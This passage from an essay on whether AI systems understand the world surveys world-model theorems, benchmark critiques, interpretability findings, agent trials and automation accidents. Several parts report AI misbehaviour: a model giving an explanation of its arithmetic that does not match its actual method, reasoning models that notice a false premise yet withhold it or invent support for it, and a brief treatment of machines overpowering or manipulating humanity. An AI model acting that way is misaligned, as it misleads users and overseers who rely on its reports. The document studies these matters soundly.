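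Something can kill people in large numbers without understanding them. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. But the virus could not prepare for a new kind of campaign against it, which left it vulnerable to people who could plan. Health workers traced cases and vaccinated the people around them, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated.

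Trial and error also needs many failures. If a thief can try one combination every ten seconds on a four-digit lock, he can try all 10,000 in about 28 hours without knowing anything about the owner. But if an alarm goes off after three wrong attempts, his chance of success is only 3 in 10,000, and he would do better to find out the owner's birthday, which might be the combination.

Blind search is most dangerous when each attempt takes few resources and failures go unnoticed or don't harm the searcher. A virus meets these conditions because it makes enormous numbers of copies and can lose nearly all of them. Software can meet them too, and it can make attempts much faster than a virus can reproduce. Heylighen dismisses the paperclip maker but warns against giving AI agents the power to replicate. If the copies varied, those that spread best would become more common, and the result might be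 something like a computer virus that could also reason and adapt.

A machine would have much more trouble learning to overpower humanity by trial and error, because an early failure would alert everyone. It could practise in a simulation, but what it learned would be useful only if the simulation resembled the real world, and someone would still have to put that knowledge of the world into the simulation.

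This kind of competence is also narrow. The influenza virus can harm people only by infecting them, and Matarić's robots can flock but cannot switch to fetching a battery. A machine seems to need more than this kind of competence to pursue one goal after another in the same surroundings.

### What long plans require

Researchers have long disagreed about how much understanding competence requires. In 1991, Rodney Brooks, who later told worried readers that AI was only a tool, proposed that a robot can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal description of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, tested this idea mathematically and found that it fails for agents that can reach a wide range of goals that take many steps.

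A *world model* is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and other things, and that a world model need not capture everything about its environment. Richens and colleagues define the term precisely for a setting where the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads from the current state to others with certain probabilities. They define a world model as any approximation of those probabilities with a known limit on its error.

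The agent gets a goal and chooses actions. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The failure rate, *δ*, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 72 percent of the time.

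The proof gives the agent choices that reveal how its environment behaves. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We have the robot bet on whether the door will open at most six times in ten pushes or more than six, and then push it ten times. The robot succeeds if its bet is right, and its first action shows which bet it has chosen. If the door really opens 70 percent of the time, "more than six" has a 65 percent chance of being right, so a perfect agent chooses it. When we raise the dividing line to seven, "at most seven" has a 62 percent chance, so the agent switches. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, even if we have never seen the door.

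The same method works for every state and action. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the estimate that we can extract from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works half the time, the formula gives the following limits on the error:

| Depth of goals (*n*) | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
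|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, because always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. But the limit shrinks as the goals get longer, falling to a tenth of its size when *n* grows about a hundredfold. Even an agent that achieves thousand-step goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain a fairly accurate model.

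The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome follows an action one time in a thousand, then with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could be very competent overall and still treat this outcome as impossible. If the outcome is an explosion, the agent's competence gives people little reason to trust its judgement of the risk.

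However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that needs to look only one step ahead can always make the best choice without having learned how likely each outcome is. To make a lamp light up immediately, for example, it must know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely. This fits the bacterium, which reacts to the food around it without planning a route.

They also ran an experiment in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. With more experience, the agents managed longer goals, and the models the researchers extracted from them became more accurate at about the rate expected from the theorem. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average.

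The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, that its choices involve no chance, and that the probabilities never change. The real world does not satisfy these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that even agents able to handle only a smaller range of goals must contain a model.

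Another assumption, that the agent can get from every state to every other state, matters more for the question of danger. The proof depends on it because the agent has to return and try the same action repeatedly. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a competent agent has an accurate model of actions that cannot be undone, such as setting off a bomb, although these are the actions whose effects people most need it to predict.

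The theorem implies that learning to reach many long goals is at least as hard as learning how the environment works, which limits how easily anyone could build a very general agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in an environment that nobody can learn to model accurately. This makes Heylighen's point about complex systems more precise, but it counts against his claim that intelligence and values are inseparable. A world model can help an agent pursue any well-defined objective, so the knowledge that lets a maintenance robot repair a machine would also help it break one.

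### What a sceptic can infer

The proof does not require intrinsic meaning. Suppose the characters Searle hands out of his room stand for actions that reliably achieve a wide range of many-step goals in an environment that the theorem covers. His rule book would then have to contain a model of that environment, even though he understood none of it.

The rule book may amount to functional understanding, since it contains the information needed to predict what actions will do, and the system acts successfully. But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. A huge lookup table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, yet it might be unable to explain anything or handle a case missing from its list. A real machine is unlikely to work this way, because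 the number of goals grows far too quickly for anyone to list them all. Broad, long-range planning therefore seems to need functional understanding, though the theorem does not strictly prove it.

Even if machines lack intrinsic meaning, it does not follow that they will be weak. Bishop makes this inference in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He uses the Chinese Room and arguments about consciousness and mathematics to predict a lasting "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone. But the Chinese Room sets no limit on how good a machine's answers can be. Even if Bishop is right about the gap, a machine weaker than a team of people and computers could still do great harm, especially where no such team is watching it.

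Bishop thinks machines that lack understanding can still be dangerous. He fears that badly designed autonomous weapons could turn a small border incident into a nuclear confrontation before people intervened. He calls this danger "Artificial Stupidity". The weapons would not need a long plan or a good model of the enemy to cause it.

People who deny that machines have functional understanding have better grounds for inferring that machines are weak, at least at causing harm that requires long and varied plans. Manipulating people into giving up control would be one example, since Davis argued that a master manipulator must know what people consider moral. But tests could show that their claim is false, because it implies that a machine will fail at long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, however well it does in familiar ones.

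Dennett suggested a test of understanding in which a robot has to make a midnight snack and be "surprised" if somebody has glued the beer glass to the shelf or replaced the mayonnaise with concrete. A robot that only follows a routine will keep trying to spread the concrete, while one that knows what mayonnaise is for will stop and look for something else.

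## What tests show about understanding and common sense in current systems

Dennett's kitchen is a good test because nobody warns the robot about the concrete. Most tests of AI are easier to run and reveal less. Researchers write a set of questions, called a benchmark, and count the right answers. This measures functional understanding only if the questions are new to the system, since a system that has already seen the answers can repeat them. Common sense is even harder to test, because people show it by noticing something that nobody asked about, while a written question usually points to whatever matters.

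### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought would be hard to cheat on. One of his questions begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer in either case, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of containers. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair.

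According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Ernest Davis, who also proposed the test about admirable dead people, wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picked the nearest noun would get half of them right. People get about 95 percent right. The rules excluded sentences that word association could solve, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

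At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 percent on similar pronoun questions. By November 2019, a system had reached 90.1 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences. The successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text, and often trained further on questions of the same type.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would produce clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence and no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now think he was right. Word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something has to be "repaired", a word people use for roofs and not for trees. This flaw explains only a little of the success, since a program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent. But other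 researchers found lenient scoring and test material that had leaked into the training text, and the models did significantly worse once the researchers corrected for these problems. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for the choice.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a clearer case of a test with a hidden shortcut. Each question gave an argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Google's language model BERT did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When the group removed this clue from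 the questions, BERT did no better than guessing.

Models have since passed many other tests of this kind. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a benchmark as solved once a model had scored at least 80 percent. Most of the solved benchmarks tested commonsense and logical reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge or reading comprehension, and nearly all the unsolved ones were recent. Scores often fell when researchers introduced a harder benchmark in the same field. The scores alone don't show whether they fell because the new questions were more difficult or because the old ones had appeared in the models' training data.

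### The octopus on the cable

Some researchers argue that no test score could show that a language model understands, because a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. Bender and Koller (2020) make this argument with a story in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day the octopus cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

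The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to convey with it. This usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants somebody to open. The octopus has seen only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation.

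*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, under this definition, a translation program could use a rich internal model of the world to interpret every sentence and still count as working without meaning, if it had built that model from language alone. In that form, the argument implies nothing about how well a system will do on tasks that take place entirely in language.

But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it could not connect its words to the world. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such questions much better and will usually suggest backing away slowly. This doesn't refute the argument, because many current systems also learn from images and from people's ratings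 of their answers. The octopus had neither, and it had never read anything about bears. Still, anyone who expected text-trained systems to keep giving useless answers in an emergency was wrong.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that text is evidence about whatever produced it, so a system that predicts text can form hypotheses about the cause. If A reports the height of the tide every hour, the octopus could predict the reports for a while from simple patterns, such as a high number following a rising one. To predict them accurately for months, it would need something that worked like a theory of the tides, with one cycle for the moon and another for the sun. Nobody would have to tell it about either cycle. Hinton made a similar point about language models in a 2018 lecture, saying that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, but "it wasn't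 put in by people" (quoted in Wright 2026, *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*).

The octopus might have an excellent theory of the tides without knowing that the numbers were about water. Some philosophers reply that a model's internal states may represent things in the world if the relations among the states match the relations among those things, as the distances on a map match the distances between towns. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses this reply to the octopus argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) collects evidence that systems which learn separately organise concepts in similar ways, and argues that this undermines the claim that grounding requires sensory experience.

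The evidence makes it more plausible that text contains a good deal of information about the world. It is weaker evidence that the octopus knows what that information is about, because the same structure can fit different things. The theory of the tides would also fit anything else that rose and fell in the same rhythm, just as Searle's onlookers could take the same characters for chess moves or stock prices.

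### Looking for a world model inside

Researchers can check whether prediction produces internal models by looking inside a network. The best-known case uses Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The model never saw a board or the rules, but the moves it predicted were nearly always legal, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

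The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs that receive only the model's internal activity and predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. But the activity might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from that list. So the researchers also changed the activity directly, so that it represented a black disc as white. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered board, which is strong evidence that the model was using a representation of the board. Researchers later trained seven other language models on Othello and reported that all of them developed similar representations.

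But Othello is a tiny world, and Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, finds no strong evidence yet that large language models have general models of this kind. She thinks their abilities may come from large "bags of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each work in some situations. Quanta Magazine compares the search for a world model to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, because researchers look for a whole model and find separate pieces.

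A model made of such pieces might work well until something unusual happened. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, studies this weakness by asking whether a system has a world model stable and flexible enough to let it reason in unfamiliar conditions (*Does AI understand?*, Harvard, 2025). In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It almost always proposed legal turns and found good routes. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets, including some that crossed over others where there is no bridge. When the researchers forced occasional detours, which a taxi driver who knew the city could have handled, the network's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about two thirds.

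Larger models use some intermediate steps to reach their answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, the replacement would not have changed its answer in this way.

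The same researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. So researchers can't rely on a model's explanations to learn what it understands, although many tests rely on them.

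Together, the results suggest that current models contain partial world models and many rules of thumb. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a fairly accurate world model, but we can't tell from their theorem whether a particular chatbot is such an agent.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people only because people tend to misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways, and that nobody should assume the same of machines. For example, a pupil who wrongly thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make that mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few good questions are enough to test whether she understands the form.

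They make the idea precise as follows. Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that a human being might hold,

$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

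So a person who gets the keystone right has understood the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets the keystone right but misinterprets the concept. The name refers to the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

In one experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Of their definitions, 94.2 percent were correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to decide whether something was an example, produce an example under given constraints, and edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and recognised that they did not.

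The researchers also ran an automated test with nine models. Each model wrote questions about a concept, answered them, and later graded its own answers. If a model rejected an answer it had given as correct, either the answer or the grade was wrong. The test misses cases where both are wrong, so the researchers treat the result as a lower bound.

The researchers doubled the error rate before publishing it for tasks where a guess would be right half the time, so a published rate of 1 on those tasks means that the model did no better than chance.

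| Task | Reported rate | Share of wrong or conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

These are still high error rates for systems that had just given correct definitions. But Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks for comparison. They show examples of mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make, and the failed rhyme is a convincing one. Other tasks are less clear-cut. In the test on psychological biases, the models judged posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts had to decide which posts showed which bias. Some people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would also miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel.

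The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may since have fallen. Some failure rates already varied widely between models. In a separate check, each model produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in the automated test, scoring 0.66 against 0.46. Reasoning also made no obvious difference to how well models used concepts. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had the lowest error rate at recognising examples but one of the highest at editing them.

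The framework gives people who deploy these systems a good reason for caution, whatever the current rates are. A medical student who passes an exam can probably handle many cases the exam left out, because examiners know what mistakes students make. A model with the same mark may fail on those cases in ways the examiners never thought to test.

### Tests of everyday reasoning in 2026

Some newer benchmarks test particular parts of common sense. *QSTRBench* (2026) covers reasoning about space and time without numbers. For example, if one event comes before another, the other comes after it. If a cup is inside a box and the box is inside a van, the cup is in the van. Two discs that slide towards each other have to touch before they can overlap. Every model did better than guessing on the combined test, and two small models run on the researchers' own machines did worst. GPT-5 wrote an average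 of 4,149 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question and GPT-5.1 only 24, so a score depends partly on how long a model works on a question before it answers.

Common sense about people includes knowing that others can have false beliefs. In a classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand false belief say that Sally will look in the basket. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models trained to reason hold up better on tests of this kind. Its benchmark results come from slightly older models because running the newest ones would have cost too much. Passing the marble test also proves less for a language model than for a four-year-old, because the model has read hundreds of descriptions of the test. Some researchers therefore change the stories to break up familiar patterns,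 and one benchmark that did this was harder for models than the original.

*RPCBench* (2026) is closer to Dennett's kitchen example. It asks models for recommendations, but some of the requests rest on a false premise, and the model isn't told to look for one. For example, a user might ask which of a novelist's sequels to read first when the novelist never wrote any, a mistake that a sensible bookseller would point out.

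In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (about 21 percent) from seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the reasoning identified the false premise but the final answer did not. The models had the relevant knowledge but failed to act on it. A person who did this would seem inattentive, or perhaps too eager to please. The written reasoning may not accurately record what happened inside the model, as the example of adding 36 and 59 shows, but the user still got an answer without a warning about the false premise.

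Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The models criticised premises best with medium-length reasoning. Severe fabrication, where the model invents support for a false premise, occurred in 5.3 percent of the responses with the longest reasoning and 1.9 percent of a group with shorter reasoning.

### A shop, an unfamiliar game and long tasks

Question-and-answer tests end after one reply, so they don't show how a system handles the consequences of its earlier decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service, while people did the physical work.

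The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. It once told customers it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

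The model could certainly have explained what a profit margin is, but it did not apply this knowledge consistently over weeks of friendly customers asking for favours. Anthropic thought that better instructions and tools would prevent many of the mistakes. Newer models with such tools did better business in a later phase, although staff could still talk them into bad ideas. The shop had no control group and only one manager at a time, so we can't infer from it how often such mistakes occur, but it revealed a kind of failure that single questions would have missed.

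Newer models have improved fastest on a test that puts them in an unfamiliar setting. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to the revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions used for all models, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

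Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with different surrounding software, including OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. The difference suggests that many of the remaining failures came from losing track of earlier events more than from an inability to work out the rules. Either score refutes the claim that such systems can only repeat situations from their training. But the games are small and well defined, and a wrong move does no damage, so a system that learns by trial and error may do very well in them and still be a bad choice for a chemical plant.

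Some sceptics expected language models to fail at anything that takes several steps. Saba argues in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* that an entity with a harmful goal would have to divide it into subgoals and know when it had achieved each one before moving on. This requires knowing what is currently true, and he says language models can never be dangerous in this way because they cannot tell true from false.

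The argument sets the requirement too high, because an agent doesn't need a general ability to recognise truth to work through a sequence of steps. If it writes a program, it can run it, read the error message, and go on to the next step once the message is gone. METR's measurements show that systems do get through such sequences. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 3.5 minutes. For GPT-5, from August 2025, the figure was 214 minutes, though METR later corrected recent values downward by up to 20 percent.

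Saba has a better case if the requirement is reliability. METR also estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In its first report on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), these tasks were roughly five times shorter. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success depends on the length of the task *t* and the 50 percent horizon *h*:

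$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and a fivefold gap gives a value of about 0.86. A model with a 50 percent horizon of five hours would then succeed 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks. If the curve kept the same shape, the model would reach 95 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes and 99 percent only on tasks of about a minute and a half. The last two figures are extrapolations, and a few faulty test tasks could distort them badly. But they show why a system can do impressive work in a demonstration and still be unfit to run unsupervised.

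Failures matter most for the risk of accidents. Someone who has the five-hour model do a hundred one-hour jobs should expect about twenty to go wrong. Someone planning misuse might accept a much lower success rate, because he can discard the failed attempts and use a single success.

Most of the failures that disappeared were ones somebody had turned into a fixed set of questions, such as the trophy and the suitcase. Poor performance in unfamiliar games lasted only a few months once researchers could score it. Inconsistent use of knowledge has lasted longer. It appears in the wrong examples of 2025, in the shop, and in the recommendations of September 2026, where models noticed a mistake and did not mention it. Nguyen calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence", and gives the example of systems that solve research-level mathematics but have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. People tend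 to assume that anyone who can do a harder task can do an easier one, so they may not check the easier one.

### Why the results leave intrinsic meaning open

Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from this mixture of successes and failures. Hinton told a conference in 2024 that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models" (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*). When he defended this view in Toronto the following year, his former student Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called such systems "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree" (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*).

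Researchers in the field were just as divided in 2022, when 51 percent of 480 surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer, who report the survey, doubt that tests designed for people can settle the question. In their account, human understanding relies on compact causal models that people can learn from little data, while language models draw on an enormous number of statistical correlations. They suggest that this may be a new kind of understanding, better suited than ours to some problems and worse suited to others.

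Their suggestion is useful for functional understanding, where we can ask which new cases a system handles, but it doesn't help with intrinsic meaning. The answers from Searle's room were already perfect, so a follower of Searle could accept all the models' successes without changing his mind.

Looking inside a model doesn't settle whether it understands anything, either. Probes of the Othello model showed that its activity carries information about the board and that it uses this information to choose moves. But a thermostat also carries information about a room's temperature and uses it to switch on the heating, and few people think the temperature means anything to the thermostat. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, because the models meet the conditions of several leading theories of representation. People who think meaning requires consciousness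 will reject those theories, and probe results give them no reason to change their minds.

The failures are equally inconclusive about whether a system has intrinsic meaning, because people also make mistakes and their words and thoughts still have it. A two-year-old who asks for milk means something by it, although she would fail nearly every test described here. A tired doctor who misreads a chart is still thinking about the patient.

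## Accidents caused by automated systems that missed the context

Tests count a system's mistakes, but the harm a mistake does depends on what the system controls. A chatbot that misjudges a question gives a bad answer, while a car or a missile-warning centre that misjudges a situation can get people killed. Automated systems far simpler than language models have done such jobs for decades, and some of their failures are well documented. For each failure, we can ask what information the system received, what a sensible person would have noticed, what the system could do on its own, what stopped it and what harm resulted.

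### False alarms of nuclear war

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet nuclear attack to NORAD, the North American air defence command, with a certainty of 99.9 percent. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar had correctly detected a large object coming over the horizon, in the right place for a Soviet attack, but the object was the rising Moon. The radar's designers had not considered that the Moon would reflect radar waves back to Thule.

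Everyone knows that the Moon rises, but nobody had built this fact into the warning system. The system had no authority to fire anything. According to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, NORAD had to confirm the alert before contacting President Eisenhower. Accounts differ on whether the staff calmly checked the system and saw that the warning was false, or felt some panic first. They had little time, since a missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a president would have perhaps 10 of those to decide. The alarm did no damage, and scientists fixed the fault within a few weeks.

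The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, was on night duty when the satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board, so relations were very tense. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). He told the BBC that he "just sat there for a few seconds" staring at the word "launch" on a red screen (WGBH, 2017). He then judged the alert false.

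According to Physics Today, he doubted the warning because he thought the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, which five missiles could not do. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a launch, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

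Petrov's main reason was common sense about what people try to achieve when they start a war. Some invented numbers show how much such knowledge can be worth. Suppose that the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, then 100,000 nights will bring about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alert has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one night in 1,000, and an alert would then be as likely to be real as false. Now suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms look like that. The odds of an attack become

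$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.5} = \frac{1}{50}$$

or 50 to 1 against. The 99.9 percent of 1960 presumably measured only how well the echoes matched an attack, and left out everything else that people knew.

Petrov's reasoning was good, but it could have failed. An attacker who knew that Soviet officers expected a barrage might have launched only five missiles for that reason. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that people credit his decision with preventing a mistaken retaliation. Nobody can be sure it did, since his superiors might also have doubted the alert. His common sense could make a difference only because the system's alerts had to go through a person.

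### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices suddenly fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five of those minutes, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 that afternoon, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

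According to the official report on the crash, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This rule is sensible on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. At one point the firms traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, according to the summary in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

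If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program with this rule sells 9,000 a minute instead of 900, even if the price is collapsing. The company's previous sale of this size took more than five hours, according to the Lincoln Daily News, or fewer than 250 contracts a minute. This one took about 20 minutes, an average of about 3,750 a minute.

A human broker would probably have slowed down when the price began to plunge, but the program could not because the people who set it up had left price out of its instructions. It lacked common sense in this respect, though its users could have made up for that with a price limit. It is also uncertain how much of the crash the program caused. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Traders who profit from price differences between markets had spread the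 fall from futures to shares within minutes. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found few convincing explanations in the official report.

An automatic rule helped to end the fall. When E-mini prices dropped too fast, the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Futures then began to recover, while shares, which had no such rule, kept falling for a while. The exchange's owner, CME Group, made this comparison in testimony and had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the trade press also reports that prices steadied after the pause. The pause rule had no more common sense than the selling program and only gave people and other programs time to react.

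### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million through about 45 minutes of unwanted trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a series of human mistakes, although it may look like another case of a program with no sense of what it was doing.

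Knight's order router took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to the exchanges. It went wrong in four steps:

1. Until 2003, the router had a function called Power Peg. A counter told it to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.
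3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked his work.
4. On 1 August, orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server. They started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The losses nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it, and it later merged with a competitor.

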